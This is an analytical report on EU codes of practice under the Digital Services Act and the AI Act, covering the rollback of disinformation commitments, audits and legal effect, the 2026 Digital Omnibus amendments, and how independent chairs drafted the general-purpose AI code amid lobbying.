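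On 22 January 2025 the Commission published the revised documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 versions and called the changes "rollbacks". Google and Microsoft were among the companies that dropped commitments. Many of the largest platforms chose not to sign up to the chapter on fact-checking, in which signatories promise to extend fact-checking to all member states and languages, use it more consistently on their services and contribute fairly to its cost.

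In a letter to the Commission, which the news site Axios reported that January, Google argued that building fact-checks into its services was neither appropriate nor effective, and that its existing approach to moderation worked. This reason fits only loosely with the code's condition for dropping a commitment, that it is no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable". False claims had remained relevant to YouTube since 2022, so Google was disputing whether the measure worked. That may be a legitimate argument under Article 35, which requires effective measures, and it might also count as a "proper explanation" under recital 104. But if disagreeing with a measure is enough to justify dropping it, a company can opt out of almost anything in the code.

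The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, itself a signatory, was disappointed by these decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*. It still called the code's recognition "a strong signal" that the EU would enforce its laws despite pressure from abroad. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in that chapter. Claes de Vreese, a University of Amsterdam professor who does not share that interest, was more critical. He said the code was not doing what it was intended to do and companies were walking away.

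The timing of these changes gives some support to Griffin, whose article appeared four months earlier. If companies thought the code had no legal consequences, they had less reason to cut their commitments just before audits began. Politics may also have played a part, because Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States that same month. Even so, companies evidently believed that they could drop whole areas of the code and remain signatories. The Commission recognised the code three weeks after publishing the shorter lists and asked for a discussion in the task force. Griffin's argument therefore works better for the commitments a very large platform has signed, which it must expect an auditor to check, than for the decision to sign them, over which it still has a good deal of freedom.

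### A platform that signs half the measures

A hypothetical video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU subscribes to 64 of the Disinformation Code's 128 measures. It accepts measures on fake accounts, advertising and media literacy. It has a sound reason to decline those on political advertising, since it bans political ads. It also declines the measures on fact-checking because it considers them unworkable for short videos.

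The auditor checks the 64 measures that the platform accepted. One of these might be to enforce its policy against fake accounts. The platform gives the auditor the benchmark it uses to monitor its own compliance, as the code's preamble requires. If the benchmark is to remove 80% of reported fake accounts within a week, the auditor can check a sample of reports to see whether the platform did so. Another platform might aim for 95% within a day. The preamble says benchmarks are expected to differ between services, so both platforms could get a "positive" opinion for quite different performance, unless an auditor questions the benchmark.

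If the platform removes only 50%, the auditor can give a "negative" opinion and recommend changes, and the platform has a month to respond. It might hire more moderators, or it might decide that the measure has become impracticable, discuss this with the task force and remove it from its list. The failure would remain in the published audit report, but later audits would have one fewer measure to check.

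Under Article 37(1)(b), nobody audits the other 64 measures. The auditor does not have to check whether fact-checking short videos is really impracticable, and the task force can discuss the platform's explanation but cannot reject it. The same auditor must also give an opinion on the platform's duties under Article 35, so the lack of fact-checking could come up there. The auditor would then assess whether the platform's measures as a whole are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The auditor might consult the code, but has no duty to go through the measures the platform left out. The Commission can also open a case to investigate the same question.

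An audit of the commitments also does not establish whether users see less disinformation. The platform could keep all 64 promises while false videos spread as widely as before. The structural indicators, which are outside the audit, are meant to measure that spread.

This arrangement gives a cautious company a reason to sign up to fewer measures. Each measure it adds is one it can publicly fail to meet, and in return the Commission only "may" consider that measure appropriate mitigation. A platform that stays out of the code has no code commitments to audit. If the Commission wants companies to sign up to more, it has to make refusal riskier by enforcing Article 35 against platforms with weak measures.

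### The missing codes on advertising and accessibility

Articles 46 and 47 of the *Digital Services Act* provide for two further codes, one on online advertising and one on access for people with disabilities. The Commission had to encourage the development of both by 18 February 2025 and their application by 18 August 2025. On 11 February, a week before the first deadline, the European Commission (2025) began a series of workshops to discuss the "potential benefits and implications" of advertising codes. When Interface reviewed the DSA's codes that November, only those on hate speech and disinformation existed.

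The accessibility code was still a plan in 2026. In *Enhancing the strategy for the rights of persons with disabilities* (May 2026), the European Commission wrote that it "will support" efforts to make platforms more accessible, including through DSA codes, but it did not name a code that did so.

The advertising code was supposed to reach companies that the DSA does not cover. A very large platform must keep a public archive of its ads and show who paid for each one. Many ads reach it through ad exchanges and other intermediaries, so it may need information from them to identify the real advertiser. These firms could promise in a code to pass the information on. But Interface pointed out in an earlier brief that they would remain outside DSA enforcement, so they would have little incentive to comply.

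An accessibility code would be weaker still, because neither the annual audit under Article 37 nor the DSA's provision on performance indicators covers it. Griffin finds no clear reason for leaving accessibility out of the audits and warns that companies could improve their reputations by signing while doing little. After lawmakers agreed on the DSA in April 2022, the European Disability Forum objected to their choice of voluntary codes over mandatory duties in *Digital Services Act fails to ensure accessibility for persons with disabilities*. Griffin suggests that by promising future codes, politicians could be seen to act on difficult subjects without delaying the law.

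The DSA has no fallback if a code never appears. Articles 46 and 47 oblige the Commission only to encourage the drafting of codes and do not empower it to impose one. For some subjects, the Commission can issue guidelines instead. Griffin described plans in 2024 for a committee to write a code on age-appropriate design, and in 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Guidelines under Article 35 could recommend advertising measures to very large platforms, but they would not apply to an independent ad exchange.

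The DSA gives the Commission less legal basis to act on accessibility. A blind user who cannot use a platform's reporting form might argue that the platform has neglected a risk to the right to non-discrimination, which Article 34 covers. Griffin considers that right too ambiguous, when applied to private companies, to create a clear duty to make the form accessible.

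## 2023 to 2026: what a code of practice counts for under the AI Act

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act lets the Commission write binding rules itself if no adequate code of practice appears. A company that stays outside a code must show that it meets its duties by other means. But a company that follows a code gets less protection than one that follows a technical standard.

### A late addition to the law

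Neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, originally asked for codes of practice. The Council wanted to extend the rules for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose AI through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts after a committee of member state representatives votes on it. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for "foundation models", its name for large general-purpose models. It also proposed a regular dialogue between the AI Office and developers about compliance and good practice in self-governance, the closest either side came to proposing a code.

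In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms". They suggested that the EU start with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and mandatory model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits), and that European standards could come later.

Codes of practice then entered the AI Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The negotiators published no record of them, so the link to the non-paper is an inference. Alexander Peukert, a Frankfurt law professor who later co-chaired the drafting of the AI code's copyright rules, considers the non-paper the apparent source. The final text supports this because it also provides for a code first and standards later.

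The three governments had proposed codes instead of untested legal duties, but the Act contains both. The contradiction in "mandatory self-regulation" partly survived, because although no company has to sign a code, a company that follows none must justify its own approach to the Commission.

### What Article 56 provides

Much of Article 56 resembles the DSA's article on codes. As under the DSA, officials only "aim to ensure" that a code has clear objectives and, where appropriate, performance indicators. In the 2024 text reproduced by SpringLex, a website that republishes EU law, the indicators and reporting commitments must reflect participants' differences in size and capacity, so a start-up can expect to report less than Google.

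The AI Act sets stricter deadlines. In the version reproduced in *Article 56 codes of practice*, a code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could use an implementing act to set "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, which would therefore bind every provider.

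This gave companies a reason to cooperate. They could help shape a code and then decide whether to sign it, or wait for rules they had no right to refuse. The threat was limited, though, because the Commission "may" write common rules but does not have to, and it would have needed the member states' committee and a good deal of technical expertise to write them quickly.

The Commission's power to write common rules did not clearly end on 2 August 2025. That date applies to the first condition for using it, that nobody has finished a code. The second condition begins with a new "if" and has no date, so the Commission could probably still write them if it later found the AI code inadequate. That could happen if models changed so much that the code's tests no longer covered their main risks.

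### What following the code proves

A code's legal effect comes from Article 53(4), which has three parts in the current text published by the European Commission:

- A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate that it meets its duties under Article 53, "until a harmonised standard is published".
- Compliance with a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers those duties.
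- A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Article 55(2), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats this for the additional duties of providers whose models present systemic risk.

Only the sentence on standards contains a presumption, although codes and standards appear side by side and companies use both to show compliance. The first sentence lets a company "rely on" a code to "demonstrate" compliance, but the company must still show that it complies. SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* contains the Act's general rule, which gives the presumption to models that conform to standards referenced in the Official Journal, and a code of practice is not such a standard.

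When lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, they confirmed that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Recital 41, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring had already warned clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the AI code does not provide legal certainty and is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

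The difference would matter in a dispute over testing. Suppose a developer pays outside experts to try to make its model help with a cyberattack, and they follow the prescribed procedure exactly. If the procedure comes from a harmonised standard, the Commission must presume that the developer has met its duty to test unless it can show otherwise. If the procedure comes from the code, the developer submits the same test reports as evidence, and the Commission weighs them against everything else it knows about the model. It could decide that the tests were out of date without overturning a presumption. This is a real possibility because Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and testing methods change faster than a code.

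### The practical advantage of signing

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the AI code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The opinion assessed the text of the code and did not establish that any company had followed it. The Commission could still change its opinion, since the code remains subject to monitoring and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general purpose artificial intelligence code*.

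Even so, the opinion helps a company that follows the whole code. If the Commission accused such a company of breaking Article 55, it would have to explain what the code had missed, or what had changed since the Commission called the code adequate. This would give the company a strong argument, though a court could still disagree with both of them about what the law requires.

The Commission has also promised to place more trust in signatories and to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code, according to Farrell and Emborg's (2025) summary of its July 2025 guidelines. Farrell and Emborg work on AI policy at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute. For a company's compliance staff, this treatment may matter more than the legal effect, because they know in advance which documents the AI Office will ask for and can prepare them while the model is still in training.

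Under the guidelines, a provider that opts out of one of the code's three chapters loses these benefits only for the duties in that chapter. Article 56(7) allows providers of models without systemic risk to limit themselves to the parts on Article 53. The Commission has also accepted xAI's decision to sign only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI code does not cover the Article 53 duty to publish a summary of training content. Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office wrote a separate template for it, which every provider must use whether or not it signs the code. A company could therefore keep every commitment in the code and still break the law by not publishing the summary.

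### What a company outside the code must show

The third sentence of Article 53(4) comes close to imposing the burden of proof that some accounts wrongly attribute to the DSA. But a company's alternative means of compliance need only be "adequate", which doesn't require equivalence to the code. A developer that protects its model with an unusual security system doesn't have to match the code's measures one by one if its system meets the legal duty.

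The Act doesn't explain what counts as an "adequate" alternative. A company that refused to sign the code would probably still compare its measures with it, since the code is the only detailed text that the Commission has called adequate. Farrell and Emborg add that non-signatories may receive more requests for information under the guidelines and will typically have to give more detailed answers.

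The sentence may also affect fines. The European Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant provisions of the Act. Article 53(4) is one of the Act's provisions, and it requires a company outside the code to demonstrate its alternative means of compliance. Read literally, it would let the Commission fine a company for refusing to demonstrate anything, without first proving that the company's documentation or testing was inadequate. The DSA's recital on unexplained refusals creates no duty to demonstrate an alternative.

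Article 53(4) of the Act refers to providers that "rely on" or "adhere to" a code and does not mention signatures. A company with political or commercial reasons not to sign could still follow every measure and offer this as its alternative means of compliance. It would then have a good case that it complies, but it could not claim the increased trust that the Commission has promised signatories.

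Article 101 requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should lower or raise it. The guidelines treat them as a possible mitigating factor, which makes sense for a company that made an honest effort and fell short in one area. If a company signed a commitment and ignored it, the commitment could instead help the Commission prove negligence, since the company could hardly argue that it did not know what regulators expected.

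### The dispute over "approved" codes

Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, but the 2024 Act did not define the word. It might have meant either of two procedures in Article 56(6). Under the first, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published their findings. Under the second, the Commission could "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" by implementing act.

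Whether the AI code had any legal effect depended on what counted as approval. If approval required an implementing act, the adequacy assessment of August 2025 was not enough, and companies that had just signed the code were in the same legal position as those that had not.

The wording favoured the implementing act, because only that procedure used the verb "approve". The Commission seemed to take this view for a time, as its published answers about the code linked approval by implementing act with using the code to demonstrate compliance. But eight days after the final code came out, the Commission announced in its guidelines that providers could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. It later repeated this position in its general answers on the AI Act, which offer companies a choice between a code "assessed as adequate" and alternative adequate means.

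Peukert agrees with the later position and reads "approved" as "assessed as adequate", partly for consistency with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct by giving an opinion on it, and the Commission can separately decide to give the approved code general validity. Peukert thinks that the drafters of Article 56 borrowed from the GDPR and the DSA, so the two steps should have separate effects in the AI Act as well. Peukert also argues that a published assessment is enough for a code that only helps a company demonstrate compliance, because that effect is modest, and that a formal act voted on by member states makes sense for something more far-reaching.

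As a co-chair, Peukert had a stake in the question, because the other reading would have left the chairs' work without legal effect. The argument from the GDPR is still a good one, because "general validity" is an unusual phrase that appears in both laws, so the AI Act's drafters probably had the GDPR in mind. But they copied it badly, since the GDPR uses "approved" for the first step and Article 56(6) used "approve" for the second.

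### What general validity would have meant

The 2024 Act did not explain what a code with general validity would do, and Farrell and Emborg considered its legal implications unclear. In Peukert's interpretation, every provider, whether or not it had signed, would have had to demonstrate compliance through the code and could no longer have offered alternative means. Because this would have made a voluntary code nearly compulsory, Peukert argued that the Commission should grant general validity only to a code that had proved its worth, and only if no adequate alternative had emerged.

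This interpretation is difficult to reconcile with Article 53(4), which let any provider that did not follow an approved code comply by alternative means. A code with general validity would have been an approved code under either reading of "approved", and the article made no exception for it. A company like Meta, which refused to sign the AI code, could have cited the article and insisted on complying in another way.

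But if companies kept that right, it is hard to see what general validity would have added to a code that the AI Office and the Board had already found adequate. General validity would have had an obvious purpose only if a code could not be used without the implementing act, a reading Peukert rejects. Each interpretation therefore left part of the text without a clear purpose. The negotiators had written these provisions in a hurry and behind closed doors, so no public record showed what they meant.

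### The law since July 2026

The Digital Omnibus resolved the dispute by removing the second procedure, so nobody can give a code general validity any more. Under the new Article 56(6), in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, publishes the result and regularly monitors whether the code achieves its objectives.

Recital 41 explains the change as simplification. Lawmakers wanted implementing acts only where they were strictly necessary, and considered them unnecessary for codes with such limited legal effect. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The word "approved" remains in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but the assessment is now the only procedure it can refer to. (The recital cites Article 54(2) alongside Article 53(4). This appears to be a slip for Article 55(2), because Article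 54 deals with the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU.)

Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the Board made the assessment together. Since the amendment, the Commission decides, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states on the Board can still object to a weak code, and the Commission would need a good reason to ignore them, but it no longer needs their agreement.

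As long as the Commission considers the AI code adequate, it can also no longer use Article 56 to impose the code's measures on companies that refuse to sign. It can still adopt common rules under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, but only if a code is missing or inadequate.

Lawmakers made a similar change to Article 50(7), on codes for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The 2024 Act let the Commission approve these codes by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether following a code is adequate to ensure compliance, and may adopt common rules if it is not. The first such code came out on 10 June 2026, and Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* reports that it is now formally adequate. The recital's statement that codes give no presumption of conformity also applies to this code.

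### Waiting for a standard

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. When Farrell and Emborg reviewed the subject in August 2025, the Commission had requested standards for high-risk AI systems but had not yet drafted a request for general-purpose models. Peukert, writing later, while the code on AI-generated content was being prepared, found that the Commission had still not made one.

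The Omnibus did not change this. It instructs the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems and the products that contain them. According to Farrell and Emborg, when the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models depends largely on how well the code works, so a successful code may postpone the standard meant to replace it. European standards bodies often take up to three years to write a standard, and technical subjects can take longer. Even if the Commission made a request at the end of 2026, companies would probably be using the code until 2029 or later.

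The Act is also unclear about what happens to the code once a harmonised standard is published. If the first standard covered only cybersecurity, Article 53(4) and its counterpart, read strictly, would end reliance on the code for every duty, because they allow it only "until a harmonised standard is published". It would make more sense to replace the code one duty at a time, so that a company could use the standard for cybersecurity and keep using the code for documentation. The text limits the presumption of conformity to the duties a standard covers, but it does not limit the end of reliance on the code in the same way.

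### DSA codes and the AI code compared

| | DSA codes | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Benchmark for judging a very large platform's measures against systemic risk | Means of demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act |
| Presumption of compliance | None | None |
| Official recognition | Commission and European Board for Digital Services assess the code | Commission assesses the code, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion |
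| Company that stays out | The Commission may count an unexplained refusal of its invitation against the company | The company must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance |
| Breach of a commitment | No fine for the breach itself | No fine for the breach itself |
| Effect on the size of a fine | The DSA does not list code commitments as a factor | The Commission must take commitments into account |
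| Outside audit | Annual audit of the commitments a very large platform has made, except under accessibility codes | The Act requires no annual audit |
| No adequate code | The Commission cannot impose one, though it can issue guidelines on some subjects | The Commission may adopt binding common rules |
| Replacement | None planned | A harmonised standard, not yet written |

Companies that don't sign a code face more pressure under the AI Act than under the DSA, but signatories are checked more closely under the DSA, through annual audits. The Commission and the Board monitor the AI Act code, so monitoring depends much more on how many staff the AI Office has to read companies' submissions.

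### One company, three cases

A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion releases a model with systemic risk in the EU in autumn 2026. It can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, which is €120 million. The AI code's safety chapter commits signatories to sending the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice for resolving doubts. If these dialogues are not enough, the Commission can demand information or access to the model, require the company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

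In the first case the developer signs the code and keeps its commitments. It sends the report on time, with its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. If the AI Office questions the tests, the developer can point to the measures it followed and to the Commission's finding that the code is adequate. But if users soon discover that the model gives detailed help with attacks on power stations, the Commission can still find that the developer failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk under Article 55. In setting a fine, the Commission would have to take the developer's commitments under the code into account.

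In the second case, the developer signs but releases the model without sending the report, because a competitor is about to launch a similar one. The Commission can't fine it just for breaking the promise. The legal question is whether the developer assessed and reduced the risks as Article 55 requires. If it did and only failed to send the report, it can offer its internal test results as alternative evidence. If it also skipped the tests, it has probably broken the law, and its signature shows that it knew what it was supposed to do. If it gives misleading answers to a formal request for information, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

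In the third case, the developer does not sign. It has its own safety policy and explains to the AI Office how the policy meets each duty in Articles 53 and 55. It can expect more questions than a signatory, and it has no Commission opinion to cite. But if its tests and security are adequate, it has complied with the Act, and the Commission cannot fine it for not signing. If they are inadequate, it faces the same €120 million maximum fine as the signatory in the second case, and the Commission has no code commitments to weigh for or against it.

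## September 2024 to July 2025: independent chairs draft the AI code

Platforms wrote the EU's disinformation codes themselves. Critics at first objected from a separate forum, and some later joined the platforms as signatories. For general-purpose AI, the AI Office assigned the drafting to thirteen people who would not have to comply with the code. AI developers could comment on drafts, meet the drafters and refuse to sign, but they did not decide the wording.

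### From the call to the final text

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, which left nine months to find drafters and participants, write a text and consult on it.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited several groups to join a "plenary", the assembly of all participants. AI developers, and companies that build on their models, had to operate in the EU or plan to. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group, so the AI Office encouraged individual publishers to work through an association. Academics could join from anywhere in the world, but only as individuals.

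The AI Office also ran a consultation, which closed on 18 September with 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September. Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every developer of a general-purpose model. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise its own risk management.

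The chairs wrote the first draft from the consultation responses and a workshop with AI developers on 23 October. A round of comments followed each draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the dates for the second round. The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December, with an online survey for written comments, and the working groups met in the week of 13 January. Workshops with AI developers and a meeting between the chairs and member state representatives were scheduled for the following week. The round ended with a plenary meeting on 27 January, and the chairs rewrote the text.

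The code changed shape each time:

- **14 November 2024:** The first draft has 36 pages of measures and sub-measures.
- **19 December 2024:** The second draft has 66 pages and a new structure of commitments, measures and key performance indicators.
- **11 March 2025:** The third draft consists of four documents with 18 commitments. Two apply to all developers of general-purpose models and 16 only to those whose models present systemic risk.
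- **10 July 2025:** The final text has three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The schedule was tight for both participants and chairs. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to read the comments and write the next draft, which was almost twice as long. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came three weeks late because the chairs wanted to take account of feedback and make the text legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*.

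The final text came 69 days after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, just in time to remove the threat of binding rules written by the Commission. Even with the delay, the chairs finished faster than the signatories of the Disinformation Code, who took a year to rewrite theirs.

### The thirteen chairs

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. It looked for expertise, independence and the ability to manage a large discussion, and sought a balance of countries and genders. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them all.

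The best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on companies' internal governance. Peukert and the AI researcher Nuria Oliver co-chaired the remaining group, where Oliver was responsible for transparency and Peukert for copyright. Most of the others had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance. The only lawyers were Peukert and the vice-chair for copyright, Céline Castets-Renard.

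Ten of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs came from EU countries, but eight worked at institutions outside the EU, including three at Stanford. Some had also worked for AI companies or governments. Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair, had been at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and later helped build the research team of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded the institute. Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies or in government, so excluding everyone with past ties to either would have ruled out much of the expertise the AI Office needed. The office instead required chairs to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and to declare any interests related to the code.

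The chairs were unpaid, which makes it harder to accuse them of writing what a client wanted, but also limited the job to people who could give up much of their time for most of a year. They signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing, so they cannot freely explain why a measure disappeared between two drafts. Peukert has published an account of the process, but it relies on public documents and general experience.

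Officially, the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" other people's comments. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground, and its call mentioned "reaching consensus". But no rule required the chairs to reach consensus. According to Peukert, they could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and they sometimes did.

In European standards bodies, the head of a working group, called a convenor, also prepares drafts but has to bring the members to a consensus. A company with a strong objection can therefore slow a standard down or bargain for changes. The signatories of the 2022 Disinformation Code had even more control, because their outside facilitators could not decide the text.

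Peukert knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation for which officials handed the drafting to independent experts in this way. The AI Act did not require this, so the AI Office could organise the next revision differently. So far it has kept the approach, using much the same process for the code on AI-generated content.

### Who could talk to them

Google and ARTICLE 19, the free-expression organisation, could both seek changes to the second draft by filling in the survey and attending the working groups. Google could also discuss the text directly with the chairs in a workshop for AI developers. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders".

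According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), developers had separate workshops because the code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop took place three weeks before other participants saw a draft. Discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all plenary participants high-level minutes.

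Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process while it was under way. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, were on the reported list of workshop invitees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the minutes never reached the other participants.

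The other 350 or so organisations met the chairs mainly in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a website where others could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The deadline for requesting time to speak about a document sometimes passed before the document was available.

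Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, but organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them.

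*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission denied giving technology companies more access than others. This denial is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops for developers. Google's complaint was numerically accurate, since just over thirty developers were on the list and nearly 400 organisations took part. But the chairs did not decide by majority vote, so a conversation with them was probably worth more than many allies in a meeting where few people could speak.

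Peukert defends the separate workshops on the basis of Article 56(3), which lets the AI Office invite AI developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academics and other businesses may only "support the process". Developers alone must comply with the duties and can sign the code, and they know best how their technology works. The chairs were also free to meet any other participant who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office gave developers direct access and also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

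The wording of Article 56(3) supports a larger role for developers, and chairs who wanted to write workable tests had good reason to question the people who run them. But that does not justify keeping the minutes from other participants, who could have used them to challenge what developers told the chairs about, say, the cost of outside testing before the next draft. A small organisation with one person following the process was also much less likely than Google to arrange extra meetings.

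### Discrimination moves down the list

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks. The second draft divided risks into two groups. Companies had to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to deal with "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and public security. This split drew strong criticism because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no such hierarchy, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre policy brief that compares all four versions of the code.

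The second draft still listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks. In confidential papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that it belonged among the optional risks. The third draft moved it there, so a developer would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

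The companies' legal argument was reasonable, because the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program can also reject job applicants because of their ethnic origin. But the Act's definition also covers harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. If hundreds of recruitment services use one advanced model, a bias in that model may affect far more applicants than a fault in any single program. The chairs could have defended either choice under the Act, and they changed their minds between December and March.

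The final text dropped the two-tier list. It recognises fundamental rights as a possible source of systemic risk, and companies must analyse whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcome this change but want a future version to name discrimination explicitly. Until then, much depends on a company's own analysis. Van der Geest had objected to the same reliance in the third draft.

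### Copyright duties become efforts

An unnamed participant from an AI governance organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

Developers often get training data from others, for example by buying a collection of texts from a data broker. Early drafts asked developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on such datasets. Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove their own compliance, whereas in a copyright dispute the rightsholder normally has to prove infringement. The third draft required developers only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk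 of infringing output.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the new copyright section as the core of the second draft in "simplified and clearer form". The section was simpler, but it was also easier to comply with, because it required developers to make an effort rather than achieve a result. A developer bound by the ban would break its commitment if its model reproduced pages of a novel. Under the new wording, the novelist would have to show that the developer's filters were unreasonably poor, which is difficult without access to the company's systems.

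Rightsholders had wanted a title-by-title list of the works used in training so that they could check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The final text did not satisfy them either. Torchio and Goodger point out that its main copyright measures apply to material gathered by web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. The measures do not cover other training data, such as posts from a company's own platform or data streamed in real time.

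Some softening was probably unavoidable. Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, not a guarantee that no model will infringe it. A code that required more than the Act would have given companies a reason to refuse it. However, Article 53 does not limit the policy to material collected by web crawlers.

### The indicators come and go

One of the main complaints about the first disinformation code was its lack of performance indicators. The chairs mentioned such indicators in their drafting principles for the AI code from the start, and in the second draft they attached them to the new commitments and measures.

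In March 2025 the European Commission described the code as a concise list of high-level commitments, with more detailed measures for carrying them out. Its announcement did not mention indicators, whereas the drafters of the 2022 Disinformation Code had added them.

Indicators for AI safety are harder to write than a count of removed accounts. A company could report that it ran 10,000 tests on a model, and nobody would know whether the tests were any good. A detailed description of the method may be more useful to an expert at the AI Office. But the AI Office would need enough experts to read the descriptions, and the public would have less to compare.

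The last revision also removed protection for whistleblowers, meaning employees who report wrongdoing by their company. Torchio and Goodger think this weakens oversight and want the protection restored. An engineer may know months before any outsider that a company has skipped a safety test.

Despite industry resistance throughout the process, the chairs kept a requirement for outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to one that already complies. This measure would have been much less likely to survive if signatories had negotiated the text among themselves, as they did with the Disinformation Code.

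### Pressure from companies and governments

The chairs changed the provisions on discrimination and copyright in the direction Google and Microsoft had requested, but this does not prove that lobbying caused the changes. Other participants may have made the same points, or the chairs may have decided on their own that the second draft went beyond the Act. Comparing all 427 submissions with the successive drafts could show whose requests the chairs followed most often. Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Policy Centre instead selected provisions that were already in dispute, which makes concessions easier to find.

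The chairs knew what the largest companies wanted. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. At an AI summit in Paris in February, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, promised there that the code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft appeared a month later.

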